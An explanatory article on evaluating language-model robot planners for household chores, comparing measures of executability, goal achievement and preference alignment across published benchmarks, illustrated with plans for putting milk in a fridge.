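# Evaluating language-model robot planners for executability, goal achievement and human preferences

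## What a robot planner produces and the three ways a plan can fail

A language-model robot planner is a language model that turns a request in ordinary words into an ordered list of actions for a robot. It picks these actions from a set of skills the robot already has routines for, such as "open fridge" or "pick up mug", and separate controllers turn each skill into movements of the arm, gripper and base. Most of this work concerns household chores, which require a lot of everyday knowledge, such as that milk spoils or that a microwave heats food. Language models learn much of this knowledge from text, so engineers have less to encode by hand.

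A plan can fail because the robot cannot carry out one of the steps, because the plan runs to the end but leaves the wrong result, or because it achieves the right result in a way that the people in the home would object to. All three can happen when a resident tells a one-armed robot to "put the milk away". The milk is on the counter and the fridge is closed. Inside the fridge, one shelf is only for a housemate's medicine, and the residents keep their milk in the door.

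### What goes in and what comes out

The planner receives the request, the list of skills and a text description of the scene, which can be fairly detailed. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) rebuilds a room in simulation from a robot's own scans to test plans before the robot moves. Its planner's prompt describes the robot (including that it has one arm), the task, and the state of every object as name-value pairs. For the milk, such a text would record that the carton is on the counter, the fridge is closed and the hand is empty. Other planners receive much less information. *LLM-Empowered Embodied Agent for Memory-Augmented Task Planning in Household Robotics* (Glocker, Hönig and colleagues, 2025) gives its planner only a list of the objects that a vision model found in a camera image, and the planner outputs which objects to move and where to put them.

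The skill list matters because a language model left to itself will happily propose things the robot cannot do. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of asking how a robot would bring someone an apple: a reasonable answer is that the robot could go to a shop and buy one. Their system, SayCan, rules such answers out. Each skill in it has a short text label, a control policy that performs the action, and an estimate of how likely that policy is to succeed from the current state. The language model only scores the labels. At every step SayCan computes, for each skill,

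score = p(the label is a useful next step, given the request) × p(the skill succeeds, given the current state)

and the robot runs the skill with the highest score. SayCan then adds that label to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" wins. Ahn and colleagues proposed 551 skills for a real kitchen robot, covering 17 objects.

This rule is limited because it looks only one step ahead. With an empty hand and the milk in reach, "pick up the milk" is both useful and likely to work, so the planner could easily choose it first. The robot would then arrive at a closed fridge with its only hand full.

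The model can instead write the whole plan at once. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) does this by writing the prompt as a Python program. The program imports the available actions, lists the objects in the room, shows a few finished examples and ends with the name of a new function, such as `microwave_salmon`, whose body the model fills in. A person or a program can then inspect the complete plan before the robot acts.

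The models have changed since 2022, but language models still plan while other components carry out the movement. Google DeepMind's July 2026 planner, presented in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), breaks a task into steps and leaves motor control to a vision-language-action model, a lower-level network that turns images and instructions into movement. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does without that network. Its model, GPT Astra, directly calls navigation, picking and drawer-opening skills on a humanoid robot in a kitchen new to the system, and each skill reports its outcome so that the model can revise the next step. Even a better model still depends on the skills. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), all such planners need the right skills in the library, valid conditions for running them and an observable sign that a skill has finished.

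### States, skills and goals

Researchers use terms from classical planning to say exactly when a plan works. A state is a full record of the facts about a scene at one moment. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a set of objects plus a table of true-or-false features, such as whether the fridge is open or the milk is on the counter. A precondition is a fact that must be true before a skill can start. An effect is a change that the skill makes to the state.

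Gauthier and colleagues wrote preconditions for a single-armed robot that fit the milk example well. To pick something up, the robot must be near it and have its hand free. It also needs a free hand to open or close a door. To put an object on a surface, the robot must be holding the object and be near the surface. Putting an object inside a container has the same requirements, and the container must also be open. After a successful "pick up milk", the milk is in the hand and no longer on the counter, so the hand is no longer free.

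They describe a planning problem as a tuple, an ordered bundle of seven things: ⟨*O*, *P*, *A*, *T*, *I*, *G*, *t*⟩.

- *O* is the set of objects: the milk, the counter, the fridge with its shelves and door, the medicine.
- *P* is the set of properties those objects can have, including relations such as "on top of" and facts about use, such as whether the gripper can lift a thing. Fixing a value for every property gives one state.
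- *A* is the set of actions, which here means the robot's skills.
- *T* is the transition model. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- *I* is the set of states the task may start from.
- *G* is the set of goal states, that is, all the final states that count as the task done.
- *t* is the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which the planner may plan.

(The tuple comes from Singh and colleagues, who use the same letter *t* for the text of the request. Anyone reading the two papers side by side should watch for this.)

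A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. Starting from a state *s*₀ in *I*, each action produces the next state, *s*ₖ = *T*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ), if its preconditions hold in *s*ₖ₋₁. If they don't hold, the plan stops there. A plan that completes all *n* actions achieves the goal if *s*ₙ is in *G*.

Running to the end and reaching the goal are separate conditions for a plan. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) give two extreme examples in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. A program that sends the robot wandering around the house is highly executable but almost never correct. A person's written instructions are probably correct, but a robot cannot run them because people leave out steps like opening the fridge before taking something from it.

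The tuple has no symbol for what the residents would tolerate. An engineer could shrink *G* to exclude states with milk on the medicine shelf, but only after learning about that shelf. *G* also covers only the final state, so it cannot exclude anything objectionable that happens earlier.

### Why the goal is hard to write down

The planner is given an instruction such as "put the milk away" and must infer *G* from it. This matters little to an evaluator who can write out *G* for every task beforehand, as is possible in a factory cell with a dozen known parts. But *HomeRobot* (2023), a benchmark for household robots, defines open-vocabulary mobile manipulation as picking up any object in any unseen environment and placing it where the user commands. The objects and wording in such tasks come from no fixed list, so nobody can prepare all the goal tests in advance. Glocker and colleagues similarly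 consider formal planning languages effective where the rules are fixed and the objects predictable, but too rigid for a household.

Everyday requests also leave most of the goal unsaid. In *TaskGround*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a grandmother who notices rain blowing into her office and asks the robot to get her cup and the small table ready there before her grandson calls. She wants the window closed, though she never mentions it, and she wants a clean cup on a clean table, which means the robot has to clean before it places the cup. They built 400 tasks of this kind in two household simulators and gave each model the full scene and the request, but not the goal conditions. GPT-5, prompted directly, succeeded in about 46% of the tasks that required only a particular final state. When the order of steps also mattered, it succeeded in 26% of tasks in one simulator and 31% in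 the other.

Those figures combine two kinds of error, since a model can misinterpret the request, or interpret it correctly and then write a step that will not run. So 46% does not measure only how well GPT-5 infers goals. When GPT-5 listed the goals and a fixed program then turned them into skills, its score on the final-state tasks rose to 73.5% and 64.6% in the two simulators, but the program also handled preconditions.

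People also write goals that are slightly wrong, or at least that others would dispute. Singh and colleagues illustrate "microwave salmon" with a possible goal state in which the salmon is hot, the microwave is off and its door is open, but many people would want the door shut. A single goal can also have many correct outcomes. If each apple must go into a jar, it usually doesn't matter which apple goes into which jar. For the 100 tasks it takes from one simulator, *Embodied Agent Interface* counts an average of more than 4,000 concrete arrangements per task that satisfy the written goal. The steps vary too. When Huang and colleagues compared programs that different people had written for the same chore, the steps that any two programs shared in the same order made up at most 49% of the longer program. Comparing a plan with a single reference answer will therefore mark down many good plans.

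One way around this is to have a language model write the goal test. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that converts the instruction into conditions a program can check, then compares them with the state it predicts after each step. Such a test can reject a plan that moves only one of two dishes when the instruction covers both, even if every step is likely to succeed. But if the model misreads the instruction, the test will be wrong too. In the 2024 experiments of *Embodied Agent Interface*, every language model translated "serve a meal" into chicken on the table when the correct goal was chicken on a plate. Similarly, a model that translated "put the milk away" as "milk on fridge" would produce a test that accepts a plan that leaves the milk on top of the fridge.

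### Four plans for the milk

Here are four plans that a planner might return for the request.

| Plan | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Go to counter, pick up milk, go to fridge, open fridge, put milk in door, go to fridge door, close fridge | The robot stops at "open fridge" because its hand is full |
| B | Go to counter, pick up milk, go to fridge, put milk on top of fridge | Every step runs, and the milk stays out of the cold |
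| C | Go to fridge, open fridge, go to counter, pick up milk, go to fridge, put milk on medicine shelf, close fridge | The milk is in the fridge, on the housemate's shelf |
| D | Go to fridge, open fridge, go to counter, pick up milk, go to fridge, put milk in door, close fridge | The milk is in the fridge, where the residents keep it |

Plan A fails on executability, which requires that the robot can parse every step and that each step's preconditions hold when its turn comes. The plan picks up the milk before opening the fridge, as a person would, but a person can open the fridge with the other hand. Gauthier and colleagues saw both people and planners make the same mistake. For "place the mug in the fridge", a one-armed robot has to open the fridge before it picks up the mug, and their planner's failures at putting a bell pepper in a cooler came mainly from violated preconditions. They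 suspect that language models learn this order from human writing, which is plausible, though they did not test it.

Plan B passes that test but fails on goal achievement, which means that the final state matches the request. The relevant goal condition, a checkable fact about the final state, is "milk is in the fridge", but the plan leaves the milk on top of the fridge. This error is easy to make when both placements are legal moves. In *PerceptTwin*, one plan left the pepper on top of the cooler.

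Plan C meets the goal condition, so a final-state test that checks only for milk in the fridge will score it the same as plan D, although the housemate would score them differently. Preference alignment means that the people concerned would accept how the plan does the task and what else it changes. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark built on conflicts between household values, argues for this sort of test in calling for evaluation beyond task completion. People may also object to how the robot handles things, even when everything ends up in the right place. In *HygieneRoboBench* (2026), a planner made all the requested placements in a leftover-storage task but broke a hygiene rule in how it gripped a food container.

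The line between a goal and a preference depends on the wording of the request. If the resident had said "put the milk in the door", plan C would have failed on goal achievement. Glocker and colleagues faced this problem when scoring tidying plans, so they scored them twice, once strictly against the intended destinations and once with credit for other placements a user might reasonably prefer. Their best model got 77.2% on the strict count and 84.3% on the lenient one. It is also hard to say what is to blame for plan C. If the scene description mentions a medicine bottle on a shelf but not who may use the shelf, the planner could not have learned who may use it from its input.

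A simulator can check each skill's preconditions and record the state after every step. This exposes the failure in plan A, and in plan B if someone has supplied the goal condition. A judge, a second language model that approves or rejects the plan, can compare the request with the simulated changes. It can reject plan B without a hand-written goal, and plan C if it has been given the rule about the shelf. A physical trial can show whether the gripper held the carton and the door opened, and even plan D may fail at this stage. In *HELP* (2025), a robot completed 12 of 15 household tasks, and errors in low-level execution could make an attempt fail even when the plan was perfect.

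## Executability: whether every step can be carried out

Plan A for the milk stops at its fourth step because the robot has no free hand to open the fridge. A program can detect this without any information about what the resident wanted, which makes executability the easiest of the three tests to automate. The test checks that each step parses and that its preconditions, such as having a free hand, are met. To parse, a step must follow the expected format and name a skill the robot has and objects the system recognises.

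### Parsing a step

Huang and colleagues defined executability in these two parts for VirtualHome, a household simulator in which a step is one of 42 actions plus the objects it acts on. Ordinary text often fails to parse as such a step. "I first walk to the bedroom" has the wrong form, and "microwave the chocolate milk" contains words that match no action or object in the simulator. "Open TV" is ambiguous, because the simulator's command is "switch on TV".

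Small models still have trouble producing executable plans. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) gave three models 100 commands for a general-purpose service robot. A plan failed if its format was invalid, if it called an undefined function, if it invented an argument or if its steps were in an invalid order. Cogito-14B, which ran on a laptop, succeeded on 17% of the commands, and on 54% when a chain of model calls built the plan. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger cloud model, chaining added only 7 percentage points. These rates reflect completeness as well as executability, because people also reviewed the plans and removed incomplete ones that had passed the automatic checks.

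Open-vocabulary tasks make parsing less clear-cut. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot planners, lets a plan refer to things the robot has not seen yet. The plan can use an object's name from the sensor log or a quoted description such as "the glass bin", and a judge with the full object list decides what the description refers to. Whether a step parses therefore depends partly on how strictly the judge matches descriptions to objects. The benchmark also allows conditional steps and scores a branching plan by its worst branch. The equivalent rule for executability would require every branch to run.

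### Forcing GPT-3 to use allowed actions

Huang and colleagues reported executability and correctness as separate scores, following a similar combination in earlier VirtualHome work. They measured executability by running plans for 88 household tasks in seven simulated homes, and correctness by asking ten people whether the listed steps would complete each task. Correctness is a rough measure of goal achievement, based on reading the plan.

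| Planner | Executable | Judged correct | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | 39.40% | 29.25% | 4.24 |
| Codex (12 billion) | 18.07% | 64.87% | 7.22 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 7.79% | 77.86% | 9.72 |
| Codex, translated | 78.57% | 54.88% | 7.13 |
| GPT-3, translated | 73.05% | 66.13% | 7.36 |
| Human writers | 100.00% | 70.05% | 9.66 |

People liked unmodified GPT-3's plans best, but the simulator could hardly ever run them. GPT-3 also scored higher than the human writers on correctness, though the comparison is a bit unfair because the humans had to build their plans in a graphical tool with a fixed set of actions, while GPT-3 could write anything.

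The translated versions use a second language model to replace each step with an allowed one. The procedure works like this:

1. List every allowed combination of action and objects. VirtualHome has 47,522 of them.
2. Find the solved task whose name is closest to the request, and put its plan in the prompt as an example.
3. Have the planner write several candidate phrases for the next step.
4. Convert each phrase and each allowed action into a vector, and score every pair as

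   score = C(phrase, action) + 0.3 × P(phrase)

   where C is the cosine similarity of the two vectors (how nearly they point the same way) and P is the average log-probability that the planner gave to the words of the phrase.
5. Add the highest-scoring allowed action to the plan and to the prompt, so that the planner continues from a step the robot can parse.
6. Stop when the best score falls below a threshold, or when most of the candidates are empty.

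Because this procedure doesn't use the state of the scene, it can guarantee that a step parses, but not that the fridge is open when a step requires it. Executability still rose from about 8% to 73%, so most of GPT-3's original failures were probably failures to parse. When Huang and colleagues removed only the translation, GPT-3's score fell to 36%.

The paper gives two main reasons for the fall in correctness. First, the translation model handled compound instructions badly. For example, no single allowed action matches "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Second, plans ended too early, partly because the simulator lacks some of the actions and objects that the tasks need, so no allowed action scored above the threshold. GPT-3's plans shrank from 9.7 steps to 7.4. The size of the fall in GPT-3's correctness is uncertain, because the difference is only about 12 points and the standard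 errors over ten raters are 6.4 and 8.4. But Codex's correctness also fell, by 10 points, so the direction is believable.

### What still blocks a plan that parses

Most of the remaining failures occur because a step's preconditions are not met. In *CAPE*, Raman, Cohen and colleagues (2022) reran the translation method on 100 tasks in the same seven homes, using a later GPT-3 model. Of the 700 resulting plans, 72.5% ran in full. Half of the 192 errors occurred because the agent was not holding the object that a step required, and another 11% because the agent was still sitting down.

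When a step fails, CAPE sends the planner the task, the steps so far and the error, such as the agent having no free hand, and the planner proposes an action to fix it. In the best version, which also gives the planner three examples of such repairs and scores candidate actions differently, 96.3% of plans ran in full and raters judged 49.6% correct, compared with 38.2% for the translation method alone. Explaining the error helped more than making extra attempts. When the system instead tried the planner's next-best suggestions, it made 7.7 corrections per plan and only 76.4% of plans ran.

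Raman and colleagues sort VirtualHome's 22 types of precondition error into four levels by how hard they are to repair. A step that opens a door that is already open needs no correction, because the plan can continue. If the agent isn't holding an object it needs, it may have to walk to the object, put something else down and then pick up the object. The hardest level includes errors such as a table with too many things on it, where the planner has to work out what to move and where to put it.

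The two papers measure correctness differently. Huang and colleagues had people read the whole plan, whether or not it could run. Raman and colleagues showed raters each plan only up to its first blocked step, so a plan to fetch milk that stopped at the fridge would look unfinished. Poor executability therefore lowers their correctness score too. This is one reason nearly the same method gets 66% in the first paper and 38% in the second, although the tasks, raters and model versions also differ.

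### Executable steps and executable plans

Executability can be scored by step or by plan. The step-level score is the share of steps that can run, and the plan-level score is the share of plans in which every step can run. A plan with one blocked step out of ten scores 90% at the step level and 0% at the plan level. A robot that carries out plans unsupervised needs a high plan-level score.

The two can be very far apart. If each step is valid with probability *p*, independently of the others, a plan of *n* steps runs to the end with probability

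P(all steps run) = *p*ⁿ

If errors are independent across steps, a planner that gets 97% of its steps right would produce a fully executable 20-step plan only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). For 90% of its 20-step plans to be fully executable, it would need to get about 99.5% of steps right.

Real errors are not independent, however. For the translation method, Raman and colleagues report that 87.7% of steps could run and that plans averaged 7.2 steps. If errors were independent, only about 39% of plans would have been executable, but 72.5% were. The errors must have clustered, with some plans containing several and most containing none. So *pⁿ* is a useful warning about long plans, but it can't convert the share of executable steps into the share of executable plans.

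The step-level score also depends on what the checker does after a blocked step, and researchers handle this in at least three ways. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) counts the actions before the first violation. Raman and colleagues skip the blocked step and continue. *SIMMER*, a kitchen benchmark (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), records the violation and, according to its pseudocode, applies the step's effects anyway.

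Plan A has seven steps, and the fourth, "open fridge", fails. If the checker stops counting there, 3 of 7 steps are executable, or 43%. If it skips the failed step and continues, the fridge stays closed and the milk stays in the robot's hand. The robot can still walk to the fridge door, but it can't put the milk in the door or close the fridge, so the score is 4 of 7, or 57%. If the checker treats the fridge as open, every later step works and the score is 6 of 7, or 86%. The plan as a whole fails under all three rules, which is a good reason to report the plan-level score first.

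### The robot that the checker assumes

Plan A is executable for a robot with two hands. It is the same plan, but the precondition for opening a door has changed. Executability therefore depends on the plan, the starting state and the rules for a particular robot, and a score means little without those rules.

A skill's preconditions can differ between a simulator and a physical robot. VirtualHome requires only that one of the agent's hands be free, but the Boston Dynamics Spot that Raman and colleagues used has a single arm. They tested 6 tasks in 2 rooms with 14 skills. The translation method produced fully executable plans in about 42% of these cases, compared with 72.5% in simulation. The skills, rooms and tasks also differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing arm alone. With explicit descriptions of the errors, CAPE made every plan executable, though raters judged at most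 half of them correct. Raman and colleagues assumed that each skill works perfectly once its preconditions hold, so these scores exclude failures of the physical skills.

Newer models make the same kind of mistake even when the prompt states the limit. Lu and colleagues told each planner that the agent can hold only one object at a time. Ignoring the agent's physical limits was still the most common cause of blocked steps in their kitchen. For example, planners told the agent to grab an egg while holding a bowl, or to slice a lemon without first picking up the knife.

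A checker's rules can also be too strict or too lenient. A rule that requires a free hand to close a drawer will reject a plan for a robot that can push the drawer shut while its gripper is full, and rules that leave out the weight of a pan will accept a plan that the arm can't perform. Huang and colleagues had a problem similar to the first, because some sensible plans needed actions that nobody had programmed into VirtualHome.

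### Reasoning models against classical planners

A classical planner is a program that takes a formal description of the starting state, the goal, and each action's preconditions and effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Every plan it returns is executable under that description, so it is a natural point of comparison for language models, at least on problems that someone has already formalized.

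In 2025, Goebel and Zips found that language models solved far fewer planning problems than Fast Downward, a classical planner. They tested nine models on 93 problems in PDDL, the standard formal planning language, and counted a problem as solved only if the plan was valid and reached the goal, which is stricter than executability. The best language models, GPT-o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4%, while Fast Downward solved 97.85%. The gap was largest in the domain closest to housework, where robots tidy objects on a grid and must deal with limited reach and obstacles. No language model solved more than 1 of the 19 problems in that domain, while Fast Downward solved 17.

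A good step-level score can mislead, as the plan lengths in this study show. Claude Sonnet 3.5 could execute about 68% of the actions it planned, against 51% for the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, but it solved only 42% of the problems, compared with 63% for the newer model. Its plans were much shorter, averaging 17 actions instead of 39, and many had far fewer actions than the harder problems needed.

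This no longer holds for later models, at least on formal problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with an independent validator. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the strongest classical planner solved 234 within its limit of 30 minutes per task. Some of the language models' valid plans exceeded 200 steps. Under the independence formula, even a 50% chance of completing 200 steps requires about 99.65% accuracy per step.

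Part of this success might come from recognising familiar puzzles. To test this, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, although its reasoning showed that it had recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. On the other four, it solved only 7 fewer tasks in total, so recognition doesn't explain most of the result. But the language models used far more computing power than the classical planners, which often finish in seconds on one processor core.

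The kitchen results suggest that executability is still an unsolved problem. Lu and colleagues gave six models 100 cooking tasks, which averaged about 27 actions, along with the available objects and the preconditions and effects of every action. Every step could be carried out in only 26% of GPT-5.4's plans, 34% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 15% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Yet *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, prompted directly, solved an average of 97% of the problems it was given from PlanBench, a set of formal planning tasks.

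Several differences could account for this. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, and its tasks come from recipes that leave many steps unsaid. The amount of reasoning probably matters a lot too, since GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort in the main kitchen test. When Lu and colleagues asked it to predict the effects of each step before writing it and raised the effort to high, the share of its plans with a blocked step fell from 74% to 38%. They credit the prompt, but they changed both at once, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the extra reasoning.

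Having the models review a checklist and correct their own drafts reduced Claude Opus 4.6's share of blocked plans from 85% to 47%. With the step-by-step prediction prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's average number of blocked steps per plan fell from 1.97 to 1.08, but the share of its plans with at least one blocked step rose from 66% to 75%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would call this an improvement, even though more of the plans would leave the robot stuck.

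Given the kitchen figures, it is risky to assume that a model's score on formal puzzles predicts its performance on household tasks. The figures don't show how well the best current models could do with more reasoning time.

### Plans that pass too easily

CAPE's experiments included SayCan, which picks one skill at a time by its usefulness and its chance of success. Raman and colleagues gave their version of SayCan perfect knowledge of which skills could run in VirtualHome. All of its plans were executable, but raters judged only 28.9% correct, fewer than for the translation method, whose plans often got stuck. Raman and colleagues suggest that the filter could keep the planner choosing actions that were possible but did nothing to prepare for the task. The 100% score is valid as a measure of executability, but it does not show that the plans were useful.

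Very short plans have a similar advantage because they have fewer preconditions to violate. GPT-2's plans averaged about 4 steps and were five times as likely to run as GPT-3's. Many of them repeated the example from the prompt, which was for a different task. Others restated the request, such as "go to bed" for "go to sleep", and raters sometimes accepted these as correct. An empty plan is always executable because it has no step that could fail. Raman and colleagues counted empty plans as errors, and these made up about 15% of the failures they found for the translation method. Any evaluation needs a rule like this, and it helps to report plan length alongside executability.

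A plan that runs only after corrections is harder to classify. It could count as executable because the final list of steps works, or as not executable because the planner's first attempt failed. CAPE's high scores are for corrected plans. In one version, 98.3% of plans ran in full but only 91.7% of steps were executable, which would be impossible if both percentages were for the same finished plans. The step count probably includes the failed proposals that CAPE later repaired.

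When someone must approve a plan before the robot moves, evaluators should score the version submitted for approval. That plan can fairly count as executable if its errors were already found and fixed in a simulator, but not if they would only show up when the robot tried it, because a failed attempt in a kitchen may change the scene or break something. Evaluators can avoid ambiguity by reporting executability before and after correction, along with the number of corrections.

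Corrections can also introduce problems that this test doesn't detect. Lu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 act in their simulated kitchen one step at a time and told it whenever a step was blocked. With a method called ReAct, which alternates reasoning and action, blocked steps fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06. But latent failures, errors that spoil the result without blocking a step, rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan. The extra actions gave the planner more chances to contaminate food or leave an appliance on, and the simulator blocked neither. Only 10% of the plans were free of both kinds of error, compared with 13% when GPT-5.4 wrote the whole plan in advance without feedback.

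## Goal achievement: whether the result is what was asked for

A plan achieves its goal if its final state, *s*ₙ, is one of the goal states in *G*. A robot can complete every step and still fail, for example by leaving the milk on top of the fridge instead of inside it. A kitchen has too many acceptable states to list, so evaluators usually describe *G* through goal conditions, such as "milk is in the fridge", and accept any state that meets all of them. When they have no conditions, they compare the plan with one that a person wrote or ask people to read and judge it.

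### Four ways to score a plan

Suppose an evaluator gives the milk request two goal conditions, "milk is in the fridge" and "fridge is closed". The strictest score is task success:

success = 1 if every goal condition holds in *s*ₙ, otherwise 0

Goal-condition recall gives partial credit:

recall = (number of goal conditions that hold in *s*ₙ) ÷ (number of goal conditions)

This second score has several names. *LoTa-Bench* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) calls it the subgoal success rate, and *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) calls it percent complete.

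The third score needs no conditions, only a reference plan. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, even if other steps come in between:

similarity = (length of the longest common subsequence) ÷ (number of steps in the longer plan)

For the fourth, people read the plan and say whether it would complete the task.

The table shows the first three scores for some plans for the milk, with plan D as the reference. In plan E, which is new and also works, the robot carries the milk to the fridge, sets it on top, opens the door, picks the milk up again, puts it in the door and closes the fridge.

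| Plan | Success | Recall | Similarity to plan D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps at all | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| A (stuck at the closed fridge, hand full) | 0 | 50% | 71% |
| B (milk on top of the fridge) | 0 | 50% | 43% |
| D without its last step (fridge left open) | 0 | 50% | 86% |
| D | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| E (milk set down on the way) | 1 | 100% | 63% |

A task-success score is only as good as the list of conditions it checks. If the evaluator lists only "milk is in the fridge", a plan that leaves the fridge open will pass.

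A robot that does nothing gets 50% recall, because the fridge was closed to begin with. It's still safer to leave recall as it is and report it next to task success. If the evaluator counted only conditions that are false at the start, "fridge is closed" would drop off the list, and the plan that leaves the fridge open would score 100%.

A planner can satisfy a much larger share of goal conditions than of complete tasks, so reporting only the conditions can make it seem more successful than it is. Chang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, as the planner for a simulated robot working with a simulated human partner. With flawless skills and perception, the pair completed 73% of tasks and satisfied 86% of the conditions. When the robot had to use learned skills and build its own map from camera images, they completed only 30% of tasks but still satisfied 56% of the conditions.

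The similarity score ranks plan A, which gets stuck, above plan E, which works. Huang and colleagues used this score only where human rating would have been too expensive. The 49% ceiling they found between different people's programs for one chore is the same score, 0.489 before rounding, so a planner that reproduced one person's program exactly would have scored no higher against another's. They took the best match when a task had several reference programs, but most tasks had only one.

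Human raters can judge plans with any wording or order of steps, but they only imagine the execution. A rater with two hands could easily miss the problem with plan A. The 70% score for human-written plans in Huang and colleagues' study suggests that raters can also be hard to please.

### Who writes the goal test

"Prep the vegetables" doesn't specify what counts as success. It could mean washing, peeling and slicing carrots for a soup, or just rinsing some lettuce. The stated goal is what the words of a request require, and the intended goal is what the speaker had in mind. Here the stated goal rules out very little, so whoever writes the test has to supply most of the conditions for success.

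The same gap exists in simpler requests. "Put the milk away" doesn't mention the fridge door, but nearly everyone who says it wants the door closed afterwards. The version of plan D that leaves the fridge open will pass if the evaluator goes by the words and fail if the evaluator goes by the intention. The person making the request knows the intention best, so ideally they would list the conditions before seeing any plan. None of the three benchmarks below has them do this.

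In LoTa-Bench, each task in the dataset comes with an instruction, a starting state and a set of goal conditions. The simulator runs the plan and compares the final state with the goal. Choi and colleagues used two sets of household tasks. For ALFRED, an existing dataset of chores such as heating a mug, they reported task success, and GPT-3 completed 21% of the tasks. For the second set, in which a typical goal is to have a cupcake and an apple in the fridge, they reported recall, which is the share of goal conditions satisfied, and GPT-3 scored 41%.

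These tests can be wrong when the command is written after the demonstration. For ALFRED, a classical planner first produced a demonstration, and crowd workers then watched it and wrote the command they thought it fulfilled. Jang (2025), in *Revisiting ALFRED*, found that these commands were often wrong. In one set, 176 of the 820 commands named the wrong object. For example, the demonstration might show an egg going into the microwave while the command asks for a potato. A planner that follows the command then fails, because the test requires the egg.

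Jang attributes 27% of the failures on the original commands to mismatches of this kind. These mismatches disappeared with rewritten commands, and GPT-4o then completed 75% of the tasks. This figure can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 21%, since the commands and prompts had changed as well as the model. But the results suggest that flaws in the test caused some of the early failures.

Another of Jang's experiments shows how much a planner depends on being told what the user intends. Some commands had two sentences. In one example, the user explains that the household usually puts cloths in the bathtub basin, then asks the robot to put the cloth in its usual place. GPT-4o completed 59% of these tasks when given both sentences and 19% when the first was removed. Without the first sentence, the planner could only guess where the usual place was. Asking would have been more sensible, but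 a planner gets no credit for asking when the test checks only the final state.

For PARTNR, a language model wrote the tests. The benchmark has 100,000 instructions for a person and a robot to carry out together in 60 simulated houses. Each instruction has its own evaluation function, a short program that checks what happened. The model writes it in three passes:

1. It turns the instruction into propositions, such as "the toy fire truck is inside the toy box".
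2. It works out which propositions must come true before others.
3. It decides which propositions must involve the same object. If the robot has to fill a cup and then put that cup on the table, it may not fill one cup and deliver another.

At first, the model got only about half of the test functions right. People corrected the functions for 1,000 instructions, and the model's accuracy rose to 92% when its prompt included the corrected function for a similar instruction. Some of the generated instructions were also faulty, so about 83% of tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct test function. People then checked and filtered the tasks, which raised this to 98%.

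The model often made its tests too narrow. For "Move the electronic cable to the bedroom", its test might require the cable to be on the bed and so fail a plan that leaves it on the bedroom desk. Even correct tests need somewhat arbitrary cut-offs. In PARTNR, two objects count as "next to" each other only if they are within half a metre horizontally.

Chang and colleagues also classify "Set the table for dinner" as a faulty instruction, because it leaves open how many places to set, at which table and with what cutlery. This is reasonable for a benchmark, since the final state can't be tested fairly without those details. "Prep the vegetables" would probably be faulty for the same reason. But people talk like this at home, so a high score on the remaining tasks wouldn't show that a planner can handle such requests.

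In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li and colleagues measured how well language models could reproduce human-written reference goals from the request. They scored precision, the share of the model's conditions that belong to the reference goal, and recall, here the share of the reference conditions that the model found. In BEHAVIOR, one of their two household simulators, GPT-4o reached 77% precision and 82% recall. In VirtualHome it reached only 26% precision and 59% recall, so about three-quarters of the conditions it wrote were not in the reference goal.

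Many of the extra conditions described steps on the way to the goal. For the task "drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer in the final goal. The same mistake with the milk would add the condition "fridge is open", and the test would then reject plan D and accept the version that leaves the door open. These results are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better, but evaluators should still check a sample of model-written tests by hand.

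### When a condition must hold

The final state doesn't always show whether a robot achieved its goal. If the instruction is "move the cup to the sink, then return it to the table", the cup ends up where it started, so a robot that does nothing would pass a test of the final state. Chang and colleagues therefore run each evaluation function over the whole sequence of states. One type of rule counts a proposition only after a different proposition has come true, and a second type lists the propositions that must still hold at the end.

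Li and colleagues handle order with linear temporal logic, a formal language for saying which things must happen before others. In its simple form, a goal is a list of required actions followed by the conditions for the final state:

*g* = *a*₁ then … then *a*ₖ then (*p*₁ and … and *p*ₗ)

Some goals are actions, for tasks like "pet the cat", in which the robot has to touch the cat but nothing in the recorded state changes. These make up about a fifth of the goals annotated for VirtualHome. If several arrangements would satisfy the request, the plan is scored against the one it comes closest to.

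Their general definition counts a condition on the state as satisfied if it holds at any time during the run. Read literally, this would accept a plan that puts the milk in the fridge and then takes it out again. Their partial-credit score avoids this problem by checking the conditions in the last state.

### Plans that run and still miss the goal

Li and colleagues also report how many plans ran in full and how many reached the goal. They gave the models the goal conditions in formal notation, so misunderstanding the request was an unlikely cause of failure. In BEHAVIOR, 91% of o1-preview's plans ran in full and 81% reached the goal. The figures were 69% and 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 53% and 47% for GPT-4o.

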